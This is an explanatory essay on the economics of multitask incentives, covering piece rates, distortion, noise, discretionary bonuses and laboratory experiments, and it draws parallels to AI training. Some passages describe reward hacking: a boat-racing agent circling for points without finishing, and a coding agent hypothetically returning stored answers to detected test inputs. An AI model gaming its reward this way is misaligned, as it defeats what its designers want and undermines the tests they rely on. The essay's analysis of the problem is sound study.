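# How AI agents allocate effort across tasks when only some outputs are observable

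## The problem and the terms needed to follow it

A multitask problem arises when one party does several kinds of work for another but earns a reward for only some of the results. Effort then tends to move towards the rewarded results, and the rest of the work suffers. Economists have modelled the problem since 1991, mostly with employers and workers in mind. Designers of AI systems face a version of it because they train those systems on numerical rewards that often leave out part of what the designers want.

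Steven Kerr described the pattern before economists had modelled it, in a 1975 article on the folly of rewarding A while hoping for B. Boettger and Greer (1994) challenged the word "folly" in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, arguing that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals. A reward scheme that doesn't match what the principal hopes for may therefore be sensible.

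### A teacher and a coding agent

Suppose a school authority ties teachers' pay to their pupils' test scores but also wants teachers to foster curiosity, which the tests do not cover. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), the basis for much of the later economic work on this problem, opens with a debate from the time about such schemes. Supporters expected teachers to work harder and take more interest in their students' success. Opponents preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers to drop creative thinking and practice in speech and writing to concentrate on the basic skills in the exam.

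Suppose a company trains a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software, and rewards it whenever its code passes a set of automated tests. The tests run the program and compare its output with the correct output. The company also wants code that its programmers can understand and change two years later, but no test checks for that. The agent gets the same reward whether its code passes with a tangle of special cases or a clean design.

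The school authority and the company are *principals*, who want the work done and set the reward. The teacher and the coding agent are *agents*, who do the work and choose how to divide their effort. *Effort* is the limited resource an agent divides between tasks, which is time and attention for a teacher and a fixed budget, such as computation, for an AI system. The term doesn't imply that an AI system gets tired. The parallel is also loose because a worker brings her own wishes to the job, while an AI system's goal comes from its designer.

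*Moral hazard* is the problem that arises when the principal cannot observe what the agent does, or cannot make pay depend on it. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016), a background note on the economics prize for Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström, explains it with vehicle insurance. Drivers with full cover may become careless, so insurers leave part of each loss with the driver. The problem arises only if the driver's interests differ from the insurer's and the insurer cannot see every careless act. An insurer who saw everything could pay for true accidents and refuse claims caused by recklessness.

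A *measured task* is one whose result is used to set the agent's pay or reward, as test scores are in the teacher's case. An *unmeasured task* is one that the principal values but whose result is not used this way, even if someone observes it. For example, a head teacher may sit in on lessons and know which teachers make children curious, but fostering curiosity is still an unmeasured task if their pay doesn't depend on what she sees.

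The simplest performance contract has the form w = a + bq, where w is the wage, a is a fixed sum and q is the measured result. *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, a textbook chapter by Rasmusen (2005), uses this form for an agent with two tasks. The *incentive strength*, b, is how much pay changes when the measured result changes by one unit. A teacher who earns 40 dollars more for each extra point on the class average has b = 40, and one on a fixed salary has b = 0. When q counts units produced, such as shirts in a factory, b is a *piece rate*.

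Raising b can make the agent work harder, but it can also change how he divides his effort among tasks. *Distortion* is the gap between the division of effort that a reward induces and the one that serves the principal best. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's factory example, a piece rate increases the volume of output at the expense of its quality. A fixed wage does not guarantee a good division either. In one of Rasmusen's models, the agent has to fill a set amount of time with two tasks, and finds each more burdensome the longer he spends on it. On a fixed wage he splits the time equally, even when the principal would gain more from an unequal split.

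For AI systems, the corresponding terms are *misspecified reward*, a training reward that omits or wrongly weighs something the designer values, and *reward hacking*, scoring well on the reward in a way the designer did not want. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), which applies the economics of contracts to AI, gives the example of a system that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing video game. OpenAI rewarded the system for points, and it learned to score highly by circling around targets that earned points, without ever finishing the race. The paper describes misspecification as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and attributes it to much the same causes that keep people from writing contracts that cover every contingency.

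Neglect and hacking are different, though the boundary between them isn't sharp. A coding agent that solves the problem with unreadable code has done the measured task and neglected the unmeasured one. If its code instead detects the test inputs and returns stored answers, it has not really done the measured task either. People do this too. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 tried to improve her performance rating by passing her geography students answers to the statewide basic-skills tests.

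### What the principal can see and what she can reward

A result can stay out of the reward for quite different reasons, and the word "unobservable" tends to blur them.

Sometimes the principal never sees the result of the agent's work. In Rasmusen's example, a firm can easily count the orders a salesman takes, but it has much more trouble finding out how much goodwill he creates, how much he helps other salesmen, or whether he takes care to obey the laws against bribery and fraud. The firm may never learn of a bribe that nobody reports. A software company has the same problem if its coding agent produces more code than anyone reads. The direct remedy is to monitor the agent. In Rasmusen's model, the principal can pay a fixed cost to check which task the agent is working on and base the agent's pay on what the check finds, which is worthwhile only if the cost is low enough.

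In other cases the principal can see the result but cannot write it into a contract. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss a contractor who remodels a home, and list courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice among the things that a contract cannot measure. The homeowner is there every day and notices all of them, but a court could hardly rule on whether a builder had been courteous enough to earn a bonus. Economists call a result *verifiable* if one party can prove it to an outsider such as a court, so that a contract can depend on it. A result can be observable without being verifiable. The homeowner still has some power over the contractor, because she can refuse to hire him again or warn her neighbours without going to court.

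In *Hidden Action and Outcome Contractibility*, Hoppe and Schmitz (2018) report a laboratory experiment in which 754 participants negotiated their own contracts. When effort was hidden, the results depended heavily on whether a contract could tie pay to the outcome. When it could, most pairs agreed on contracts that gave the agent enough incentive to work hard.

AI training has no court, so the nearest counterpart to an unverifiable result is a quality that designers recognise but do not know how to turn into a reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a self-driving car, which a designer can reasonably reward for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but will find it hard to reward for accommodating other drivers so that traffic flows. An experienced programmer may also recognise maintainable code when she reads it but lack a reliable way to score every program a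 training run produces.

The principal can see other results, and could in principle reward them, but they appear too late or depend too much on chance. The Nobel Prize note describes a manager whose performance pay emphasises short-term cash flow and who may therefore neglect the company's long-term health. Its long-term health will become clear eventually, perhaps years after the bonus. A teacher's effect on curiosity may show in what her pupils choose to study at twenty, but by then other teachers, parents and luck will also have influenced that choice.

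If a result depends heavily on luck, pay based on it rewards and punishes luck, and an agent who dislikes risk will want compensation for bearing it. The standard conclusion, given in the Nobel Prize note, is that pay should depend less on performance when effort is harder to infer from performance. Rasmusen points out that if an agent did the same job 50 times with independent luck each time, the luck would average out and the principal could estimate the agent's effort accurately. Repetition would not help in this way if the principal couldn't observe the output.

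Holmstrom and Milgrom's model represents both noisy and invisible results by the variance of the measurement error, which is zero for a perfect measure and infinite for a task that nobody can measure. This simplifies the algebra but obscures differences that matter to a principal deciding what to do, since a second look, a threat to end the relationship and a longer run of observations each help with a different obstacle.

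### Two ways in which tasks pull against each other

Tasks can compete for an agent's limited effort. For example, a factory worker who has to produce goods and also look after the machine produces nothing while oiling it. *Effort substitution* means that more effort on one task makes effort on another more costly, so the agent puts less into the other task. In the version that Holmstrom and Milgrom use most, the agent's cost depends only on the total effort across all tasks, and each additional unit of effort costs more than the last.

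Suppose the burden of a shift equals the square of the hours worked. An hour of machine care then adds 1 to the burden of a worker who does nothing else, but 15 to the burden of a worker who has already spent seven hours on production (64 minus 49). A piece rate that leads him to spend longer on production therefore makes care more burdensome, although the machine needs as much oil as before. Tasks can also support each other. If preparing pupils for the test makes it easier for a teacher to teach higher-order thinking, rewarding test preparation, the measured task, becomes more attractive.

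Tasks can also clash through their results. Think of a shop assistant who sells two brands of coffee. Every customer whom he talks into the first brand is a customer less likely to buy the second, however energetic he is. These are *conflicting tasks*: effort on one directly lowers the chance of success in the other. Eva Hoppe and David Kusterer studied them in *Conflicting Tasks and Moral Hazard* (2011), and the chapter on the subject in Kusterer's doctoral dissertation sets the matter out with a merchant who sells two products. The probability that product 1 sells is

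α + ρa₁ − γa₂

where a₁ is 1 if the seller promotes product 1 and 0 if he does not, and a₂ does the same for product 2. The base chance of a sale is α, promoting a product raises its own chance by ρ, and promoting the other product lowers it by γ. The formula for product 2 is the mirror image. If γ is zero, the tasks do not conflict.

Suppose α and ρ are both 0.4 and γ is 0.2. Without promotion, each product has a 40 per cent chance of selling. If the seller promotes only product 1, its chance rises to 80 per cent and product 2's falls to 20. If he promotes both, each has a 60 per cent chance. Adding the second promotion therefore raises its own product's chance by 40 points but lowers the other's by 20, so a seller whose pay depends on both sales has reason to hesitate before promoting both.

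Conflict can discourage effort even when every result is measured. In Kusterer's model, the merchant can count the sales of both products and pay for both, but she cannot contract on the promotion itself. Effort substitution plays no part in this, because promoting one product takes the seller the same effort whether or not he also promotes the other.

The teacher and the coding agent may face either difficulty, or both. Test practice takes hours that could have gone to open discussion, which is substitution. If the practice also bores pupils so much that they lose interest in the subject, it damages the unmeasured result directly. Similarly, a coding agent may use up its computation on passing tests and have none left for tidying the code, or it may make the code worse by adding a special case for every failing test. The remedy depends on which difficulty is present. A longer school day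 or more computation could relieve substitution, provided that the agent has some reason to use the extra on the unmeasured task, but it would do little about practice that puts pupils off the subject.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that, under certain assumptions about the agent's costs and what the principal can measure, a fixed wage can be the best contract even when a good objective measure exists for some of the work. The proof cannot establish how often real jobs meet those assumptions.

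Experiments with people test the conditions. In a laboratory, the researcher sets the cost of effort and the value of each result, so she knows what the theory predicts, and she can record effort that an employer would not see. She can also find motives that simple models leave out. Kusterer reports that some participants put effort into both of two conflicting tasks against their own financial interest, mostly after a generous wage offer. Researchers have less control in factories and schools, but they can study people in real jobs, who have careers and colleagues to consider.

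Experiments on AI systems are needed to show whether they behave as people do when a reward leaves something out, because results about people cannot establish this. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who is paid for each box she carries across a room. Her contract never mentions vases, but she will walk around one in her path because she expects to be blamed or billed if she breaks it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such expectation and will ignore the vase.

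## Economic theory: why paying for one task can reduce effort on another

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a piece rate for one task can reduce or increase effort on an unmeasured task, depending on how the tasks interact in the agent's own costs. A few properties of those costs determine which happens.

### How the agent responds to a piece rate

The agent chooses how much effort to put into each of two tasks, e₁ and e₂. For a teacher, e₁ might be effort spent on basic skills and e₂ effort spent on higher-order thinking. C(e₁, e₂) is the agent's personal cost of each combination, expressed in money, and V(e₁, e₂) is its value to the principal. The principal sees neither effort directly. She has a measure of task 1, q = e₁ + noise, but none of task 2, so she pays w = a + bq, where a is a fixed sum and b is the piece rate.

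Holmstrom and Milgrom justify restricting pay to a straight-line formula with a result they proved in 1987. If the agent can keep adjusting his effort as he watches his results accumulate, then under their assumptions the best contract bases pay only on the final total, at a constant rate. They consider the model most suitable for pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, in jobs where profit builds up from steady effort.

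They also assume that, up to some limit, the agent would rather work than sit idle, so he puts some effort into his tasks even on a fixed wage. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) uses a version of the model to interpret a field experiment in Chinese factories. It suggests that the agent may prefer some work because he cares about his employer or finds doing nothing boring.

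The agent's response depends on a few properties of the cost function:

- C₁ is the cost of one more unit of effort on task 1, and C₂ is the same for task 2.
- C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which those costs rise as the agent does more of the same task.
- C₁₂ is the change in C₂ when effort on task 1 rises by one unit. It is positive when the tasks are substitutes, as in the case of effort substitution, and negative when work on one makes the other easier.

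The agent adds effort to each task until another unit would cost him exactly as much as it earns him. Task 1 earns b per unit and task 2 earns nothing, so his choice satisfies two conditions:

C₁ = b

C₂ = 0

Now suppose the principal raises b slightly. The agent does more of task 1, and each extra unit changes C₂ by C₁₂. To bring C₂ back to zero, he has to change his effort on task 2 by −C₁₂/C₂₂ for every unit he adds to task 1. Hong and colleagues work through the two conditions together and obtain the full response to a one-unit rise in b:

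change in e₁ = C₂₂ / (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²)

change in e₂ = −C₁₂ / (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²)

The denominator is positive if the cost function is strictly convex, which means roughly that each extra unit of effort is harder than the last, whatever the mix of tasks. Raising the piece rate therefore always increases effort on task 1. It reduces effort on task 2 if C₁₂ is positive and increases it if C₁₂ is negative.

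Neither condition includes the principal's value, V, so the agent cuts back on task 2 by the same amount whether the principal loses a little or a lot as a result.

### A worked example

Suppose the agent's cost is

C = ½(e₁² + e₂²) + ½e₁e₂ − 6(e₁ + e₂)

and the value to the principal is e₁ × e₂. The squared terms make each task more tiring the more of it the agent does. The middle term makes the tasks compete, with C₁₂ = ½. The last term is the satisfaction he takes in working, worth 6 per unit of effort. Because the principal's value is a product, she needs both tasks, and any amount of one is worthless without the other.

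The agent's two conditions become e₁ + ½e₂ − 6 = b and e₂ + ½e₁ − 6 = 0. Their solution is e₁ = 4 + 4b/3 and e₂ = 4 − 2b/3, so each increase of 3 in the piece rate raises effort on the measured task by 4 units and lowers effort on the other by 2.

| Piece rate b | Effort on task 1 | Effort on task 2 | Value to principal | Agent's effort cost | Value minus effort cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 | −24 | 40 |
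| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 18 | −22.5 | 40.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 | −18 | 34 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A negative cost means the agent's satisfaction from the work outweighs its burden. The last column leaves out pay because pay only moves money from the principal to the agent.

At a piece rate of 6, the principal gets nothing of value because the agent has stopped doing task 2. If she looked only at q, she would think the scheme a great success, since the measured result has tripled and the agent's total effort has risen from 8 to 12.

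A weak incentive does slightly better than none. Value minus effort cost is 40 + 8b/3 − 14b²/9, which peaks at 41.1 when the piece rate b is 6/7, or about 0.86. If the principal could set both effort levels directly, she would choose 12 units of each, and value minus effort cost would be 72. The best piece rate therefore gains just over 1 of the 32 points between a fixed wage and this ideal.

Paying for one task can raise effort on the other if work on each makes the other easier. If the cost function contains −½e₁e₂ instead of +½e₁e₂, and the satisfaction term is 2 instead of 6, the agent still chooses (4, 4) on a fixed wage. A piece rate of 3 then leads him to choose (8, 6), so effort on the unmeasured task rises from 4 to 6 even though it isn't rewarded. This case corresponds to the teacher whose test preparation makes higher-order thinking easier to teach.

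### The best piece rate

The worked example ignores noise in the measure. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a risk-averse agent requires extra pay of ½rσ²b² for bearing that noise, where r is the agent's risk aversion, σ² is the variance of the noise, and b is the piece rate. Doubling the piece rate therefore quadruples the extra pay required.

The principal and agent together do best when V − C − ½rσ²b² is as large as possible, because they can share the total through the fixed sum, a. Raising b brings more of task 1, changes task 2 and adds risk. At the best piece rate these effects balance, which gives

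b = (V₁ − V₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

V₁ and V₂ are the values to the principal of one more unit of effort on task 1 and task 2. The agent gives up C₁₂/C₂₂ units of effort on task 2 for each unit he adds to task 1, so the numerator is the value of the added unit minus the value of the effort it displaces. At the best piece rate in the worked example, V₁ is 3.43, V₂ is 5.14 and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, so the numerator is 3.43 − 0.5 × 5.14 = 0.86.

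If C₁₂ is negative, the numerator exceeds V₁. The principal should then pay more for task 1 than she would if it were the agent's only task, because paying for task 1 also increases effort on task 2.

The denominator lowers the piece rate to account for risk. It equals 1 if the agent is risk-neutral or the measure has no noise. The expression in brackets, C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂, is how much b has to rise to elicit one more unit of task 1. It is large when the agent barely responds to incentives, so the principal has to expose him to a lot of risk to get a little extra work. In the worked example the expression equals ¾, and raising rσ² to 4 lowers the best piece rate from 0.86 to 0.375.

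The evidence for this risk adjustment is weak. Canice Prendergast's *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) discusses the standard test, which is whether firms use less incentive pay in more uncertain environments. The data have given little support to this trade-off. The multitask argument doesn't depend on the risk adjustment. Setting r to zero removes the denominator and leaves the numerator unchanged, and the 0.86 in the example was calculated that way.

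Competing tasks also cause no distortion in how the agent divides his effort if the principal can measure all of them. Zuo (2024), in *Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments*, studies an agent who is indifferent to risk and a principal who has an unbiased but noisy signal of every task. Suppose doubling all efforts multiplies the agent's cost by four. If the principal pays only for results and offers no fixed sum, her best contract pays the agent half of each task's value, however much effort on one task raises the cost of effort on another. For tasks worth 10 and 4 per unit, the agent would earn 5 and 2 per unit. He works less than would be ideal but divides his effort in the right proportions.

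### When the best piece rate is zero

The case for a fixed wage is clearest when the agent's disutility from work depends only on his total effort, e₁ + e₂. He then finds an hour on either task equally burdensome, so if one task pays even a cent more per hour, he has no reason to spend any time on the other.

Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to the home contractor. The homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time but not how courteous he is, and they assume that the job is worth nothing to the homeowner if the contractor ignores the unmeasured part. On a fixed wage, he works until further work becomes a burden. He doesn't care how he divides those hours, so he is willing to follow the homeowner's wishes. With a bonus for finishing on time, he puts every hour into speed, and the job is worth nothing to the homeowner. With a penalty for finishing on time, he neglects speed altogether.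 The homeowner does best by offering neither a bonus nor a penalty, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

Holmstrom and Milgrom offer this as an explanation for why home remodelling contracts seldom include a bonus for timely completion, although delays are common and disruptive, while contracts for commercial buildings often do. Commercial construction is more standardised, so the buyer can specify and monitor quality, and a bonus for speed is less likely to make the builder neglect it. They acknowledge another plausible explanation for the difference, which is that homeowners often change the design midway, and this would nullify a deadline.

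The result is extreme because the tasks are perfect substitutes. In the worked example, the agent tires of each task separately, so a small piece rate doesn't make him abandon task 2, and the best rate is small but positive.

The piece rate can also be zero because the measured task displaces something more valuable. Suppose the cost function is the same as in the example, but the principal's value is e₁ + 3e₂. One more unit of task 1 is worth 1 but displaces half a unit of task 2, which is worth 1.5. The numerator is −0.5, so the principal would like to charge the agent for each unit of measured output. But a charge is useless if the agent can lower the measured output at no cost to himself, as a factory worker could by hiding finished shirts. The best piece rate is then zero, even if the count of shirts is perfectly accurate.

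If an agent dislikes doing even the first unit of a task, a tiny piece rate elicits no effort. The principal must offer a rate high enough to overcome this reluctance, and that rate already exposes the agent to some risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe this as a fixed cost of providing incentives, which the principal may prefer to avoid by leaving the task out of the contract.

### Distortion and noise in a measure

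So far the measure has recorded only task 1, but real measures usually combine several kinds of work in one number. Prendergast (1999) names George Baker's 1992 article, alongside Holmstrom and Milgrom's work, as a source of the multitask theory. Baker studied measures that are good guides only in some circumstances. For example, a salesman may be able to tell which customers will be profitable when his employer cannot. If he earns the same commission on every sale, he will pursue the easy sales rather than the profitable ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that their model covers such cases if one treats the agent's effort in each circumstance as a separate task.

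In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker (2002) describes a performance measure by its distortion and its risk. Distortion depends on the angle between two arrows, drawn with one axis for each task. One arrow shows how much effort on each task adds to what the principal values, and the other shows how much it adds to the measure. The smaller the angle, the less distorted the measure. The arrows' lengths don't matter, because if a measure counts everything double, the principal can halve the piece rate.

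Suppose a school authority values basic skills and curiosity equally, so its arrow is (1, 1), and putting effort e into either task costs a teacher ½e². Unlike the agent in the worked example, this teacher makes no effort without pay. Ideally, the teacher would put one unit of effort into each task, which yields a value of 2 at a cost of 1, for a surplus of 1. A test that covers only basic skills has the arrow (1, 0), at 45 degrees to the authority's. The best piece rate on that test is 1. At that rate, the teacher puts one unit of effort into basic skills and none into curiosity, and the surplus is ½.

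Suppose the authority adds open-ended questions, so that effort on curiosity raises the score half as much as effort on basic skills. The arrow is then (2, 1), and the angle falls to about 18 degrees. At the best piece rate, 0.6, the teacher puts 1.2 units of effort into basic skills and 0.6 into curiosity, and the surplus rises to 0.9. If the score instead rose with each hour of drill and fell by the same amount with each hour of open discussion, the arrow would be (1, −1) and the angle 90 degrees. A measure at that angle is useless, so the best piece rate would be zero.

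Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows that these numbers follow a simple rule. If the agent doesn't mind risk, the share of the ideal surplus that a measure can deliver is the square of the cosine of the angle, which is ½ at 45 degrees and 0 at 90. If he does mind risk, a second factor multiplies that share:

1 / (1 + rσ²/m²)

Here m is the length of the measure's arrow, so σ²/m² is the noise relative to how strongly the measure responds to effort.

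Averaging repeated measurements reduces noise but not distortion. Suppose the authority replaces the test with classroom inspections that reflect both tasks equally but are very noisy, with r = 1 and σ² = 4. The arrow is (1, 1), so there is no distortion, but the noise reduces the surplus to a third of the ideal, compared with one half under a noiseless basic-skills test. If the authority averages four independent inspections, the variance falls to 1 and the share rises to two-thirds. Averaging four basic-skills tests would leave the angle at 45 degrees and the share no higher than one half. Likewise, a company cannot learn whether people will be able to maintain its coding agent's code by rerunning the same automated tests.

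Distortion does harm even when nobody minds risk, whereas noise in this model is costly only because the principal must pay the agent to bear the risk it creates.

The angle predicts the loss correctly only if the tasks are independent and equally costly to the agent, because the effort a measure induces depends on the agent's costs as well as on the measure. Budde gives an example in which the principal values only task 1, the measure counts both tasks equally, and effort on either task makes the other easier. The angle is 45 degrees, which suggests that the measure can deliver half of the ideal surplus. It can actually deliver three-quarters, because even the ideal division of effort includes some work on task 2 to make task 1 easier.

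### Remedies and the objections to them

The most direct remedy, which follows from the formula for the best piece rate, is to pay less for the measured task so that the agent loses less pay by working on the other one. Prendergast predicts more generally that jobs with a lot of room for shifting effort will not have explicit performance pay.

This remedy works only if the agent is willing to do the unmeasured task without a reward. Without the satisfaction term, −6(e₁ + e₂), the agent in the worked example does nothing on a fixed wage and does only task 1 at any positive piece rate, so the principal gets no value however much she pays. Weak incentives can preserve an agent's willingness to do the unmeasured task but cannot create it, so the designer of an AI system would have to supply it in some other way.

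The principal can change who owns the business as well as the piece rate. Holmstrom and Milgrom compare fast-food outlets run by franchisees with those run by employed managers. Franchisees keep at least 90 per cent of sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned outlets typically receive no explicit incentive tied to sales or profit. An employed manager with a large sales bonus might neglect the outlet's long-term value, which is hard to measure and belongs to the company. A franchisee has a stake in that value, so strong rewards for current sales are less likely to make her neglect it. But ownership also transfers risk to her. If the outlet's value fluctuates a lot and she is averse to risk, employment on a fixed wage may be better.

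A principal who cannot reward a task can also encourage it by restricting the agent's other activities. Holmstrom and Milgrom predict that employers will limit personal business more strictly for a bureaucrat on a fixed wage than for a salesperson on commission, who loses money by making private calls. A ban is easy to enforce but crude. In their model, the principal may forbid one activity and allow a less valuable one, because the agent would spend too much time on the first.

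#### Grouping tasks by how easily the principal can measure them

If one agent does only measured tasks and another does only unmeasured ones, the principal can pay the first a high piece rate without drawing effort away from the second. Holmstrom and Milgrom model this with two identical agents and many small tasks. They find that each task should belong to just one agent, since two agents who share a task both bear the risk in its measurement, and that the two jobs should differ even though the agents are identical. One agent should take the hardest tasks to measure, with weaker incentives and less strenuous work, and the other should take the rest.

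Holmstrom and Milgrom point out, however, that some tasks can't be divided between workers. A worker on piece rates can always trade care for speed, and an employer can't make one person responsible for how quickly a shirt is made and another for how well. The same is true of a program's correctness and readability. Holmstrom and Milgrom add that their model exaggerates the principal's freedom to design jobs, and that a need to equalise workloads could reverse some of the results.

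In Corts's (2007) analysis, by contrast, teams whose members are jointly accountable for results are best when the multitask problem is severe or the extra risk is not too costly. Splitting tasks between individuals is therefore not a general solution, even in theory.

#### Discretionary bonuses in long relationships

A head teacher who sees which teachers make children curious could pay them a discretionary bonus. No court could enforce her promise, because curiosity can't be verified, but she may keep it so that teachers believe her next year. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, working paper 1993, journal article 1994) analyses how such bonuses combine with formal pay based on objective measures. The bonus can reward what the objective measure omits, and so reduce the distortion that measure causes. Later laboratory experiments have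 tested such bonuses.

The weakness is that the principal may break her promise. Suppose a firm owes 300 in discretionary bonuses. If it refuses to pay, its workers stop trusting it, and it has to rely on objective measures alone, which lowers its profit by 40 a year. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, losing 40 a year forever is equivalent to losing 400 now. This is more than the 300 the firm would save by refusing, so it pays.

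Now suppose the objective measure improves, so that doing without trust costs the firm only 20 a year. That loss is equivalent to 200, so the firm gains by keeping the 300 instead of paying it. Workers who foresee this will not believe the promise. Baker and colleagues prove a result of this kind: if objective measures are close enough to perfect, no discretionary bonus is feasible. Improving a measure can therefore end the discretionary bonuses that were compensating for its remaining faults.

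#### Keeping the agent unsure which measure will count

The principal can also wait until the work is over to reveal how much each task counts toward the reward. A school authority might announce that it will base this year's bonus on either mathematics or writing, then choose between them at random after the teaching has ended.

Suppose a teacher divides ten hours between mathematics and writing. The authority then picks one subject at random, with equal odds, and pays her 10 dollars for each hour she spent on it. If she spends all ten hours on mathematics, she earns either 100 dollars or nothing. If she spends five on each, she earns 50 dollars for certain. The average is the same, so a risk-averse teacher prefers the even split. If the authority instead paid 5 dollars for every hour on either subject, she would earn 50 dollars however she divided her time, and a slight preference for mathematics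 would be enough to make her neglect writing.

Uncertainty helps most when the principal needs both tasks and the agent has only a weak preference between them. A teacher who strongly prefers mathematics will put more effort into it and accept the gamble, and the authority then has to compensate her for the risk she bears. A teacher who is indifferent to risk has no reason to hedge, because the lottery is worth the same to her as the fixed 5 dollars.

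The remedy also works only if the principal can measure every task that might come up. Testing either mathematics or writing at random may stop teachers from neglecting writing, but it gives them no reason to foster curiosity if neither test measures it.

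## Laboratory experiments in which only one of two tasks is paid

A discretionary bonus should not work between strangers who deal with each other only once, because the principal loses no future trust by withholding it. *Fairness and Incentives in a Multi-Task Principal-Agent Model* (2004) tests whether people pay such bonuses anyway. To Fehr and Schmidt's knowledge, theirs was the first laboratory experiment on a principal and an agent with more than one task.

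### A piece rate or an unenforceable promise

The agent chose two effort levels, e₁ and e₂, each a whole number from 1 to 10. The principal earned 10 × e₁ × e₂ tokens before paying him, so effort on one task was worth more to her when he put more into the other. His cost depended only on his total effort, the case where theory predicts the most neglect of unpaid work. The minimum total of 2 cost him 10 tokens, each further unit cost 5 until the total reached 10, and each unit after that cost 10. Full effort on both tasks therefore cost 150 tokens and produced 1,000, a surplus of 850.

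Both players saw both efforts, but only e₁ was verifiable. The principal could offer one of two contracts, each with a fixed wage. The piece-rate contract added a payment for each unit of e₁, and the bonus contract added an announced bonus that she was free to withhold. Under either contract she also stated the efforts she wanted, and the binding part of the pay had to cover the cost of those efforts. If the agent refused the offer, both earned nothing.

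The players were 66 students in Munich, half of them principals and half agents. Each played ten rounds, with a new anonymous partner every time. Players did not know how their partners had behaved in earlier rounds, so they could not build reputations. A hundred tokens were worth one euro.

Suppose first that all players care only about their own money. Under a piece rate, the agent earns nothing from task 2, so he leaves e₂ at 1. Each unit of e₁ is then worth 10 tokens to the principal. Each unit costs the agent 5 tokens up to e₁ = 9, where his total effort reaches 10, and 10 tokens after that. The principal's best offer is 5 tokens per unit, just enough to get nine units from him, plus a fixed wage of 5. This brings his pay to 50, which equals his cost. Her profit is 90 − 50 = 40 tokens, and his is zero.

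Under a bonus contract, a selfish principal does not pay the bonus after the agent has done the work. The agent foresees this and chooses an effort of 1 on each task. The output is worth 10 tokens, which only covers the agent's cost, so neither of them earns anything. A selfish principal should therefore always offer a piece rate, which yields 40 tokens out of a possible 850.

### What the participants did

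Principals offered bonus contracts in 267 of 330 cases (80.9 per cent) and piece rates in the other 63. The share of bonus contracts was above 70 per cent from the first round, so principals preferred them even without experience of the game. Agents rejected six of the bonus offers and seven of the piece-rate offers.

| | Piece rate, selfish prediction | Piece rate, observed mean | Bonus, selfish prediction | Bonus, observed mean |
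|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort on task 1 | 9 | 8.95 | 1 | about 6 |
| Effort on task 2 | 1 | 2.75 | 1 | about 6 |
| Total effort | 10 | 11.70 | 2 | 12.05 |
| Principal's profit (tokens) | 40 | 67 | 0 | 237 |

Total effort was about the same under the two contracts, and the small difference is not statistically significant. However, agents divided their effort very differently, which matters a great deal when value depends on the product of the two efforts. Twelve units of effort produce 360 tokens when split 6 and 6, but 200 when split 10 and 2. Agents also earned more under bonus contracts than under piece rates.

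Agents set their effort on task 2 (e₂) to its minimum in 26 of the 56 piece-rate contracts they accepted, or 46 per cent, although Fehr and Schmidt write that almost all agents on a piece rate disregarded the task. In the first few rounds some agents chose levels of 3 to 5, but by rounds nine and ten the average had fallen to the minimum. This looks like learning, but very few cases support it, since only three piece-rate contracts were in force in the last round.

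Some of the early effort on task 2 was probably a response to generous wages. The average fixed wage in accepted piece-rate contracts was about 100 tokens, far above the 5 that a selfish principal would offer, and agents with higher wages put somewhat more effort into task 2. But the response was weak. Fehr and Schmidt estimate that a principal had to raise the wage by about 62 tokens to get one more unit of effort on task 2, and many generous principals lost money because their agents took the wage and left e₂ at 1.

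Principals chose which contract to offer, and those who offered piece rates may also have differed in what they demanded or how much they were willing to pay, so the gap in profit between 237 and 67 tokens does not measure the effect of the contract alone. But letting principals choose also showed that ordinary participants saw the weakness of a piece rate without instruction in economics.

Effort under the bonus contracts averaged about 6 on each task, but in 66 of the 261 accepted contracts the agent chose the minimum on both tasks, and in 89 he chose at least 9 on both. The bonuses that principals paid largely explain this split. Principals almost never rewarded a total effort below 10, but they paid an average of more than 250 tokens for the maximum effort, which cost the agent 150 tokens. On average, agents did not profit from totals in between.

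Principals also paid smaller bonuses when agents divided their effort unevenly. In Fehr and Schmidt's estimates, each extra unit of total effort raised the bonus by about 12 tokens, and each unit of difference in effort between the two tasks reduced it by about 25. An agent who had divided his effort evenly and then added one unit to a single task could therefore expect to lose about 13 tokens. The bonus a principal had announced had no detectable effect on the bonus she paid. Principals paid no bonus in 45 of the 175 cases in which the agent put in 10 or more units of effort.

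### Fairness as an explanation

Selfish players would not behave like this. Fehr and Schmidt explain the results with a theory of inequity aversion that they had published in 1999, in which some people dislike unequal outcomes enough to give up money to avoid them. With two players, a person's satisfaction is

U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

where x is her own payoff and y the other player's. The weight α measures how much she minds being behind, and β how much she minds being ahead. If she is ahead and hands over one token, she loses the token but narrows the gap by two, which is worth 2β to her. She will therefore share if β is more than one half. From earlier experiments in which people divided sums of money, Fehr and Schmidt take about 40 per cent of players to be inequity-averse in this sense and 60 per cent to be selfish.

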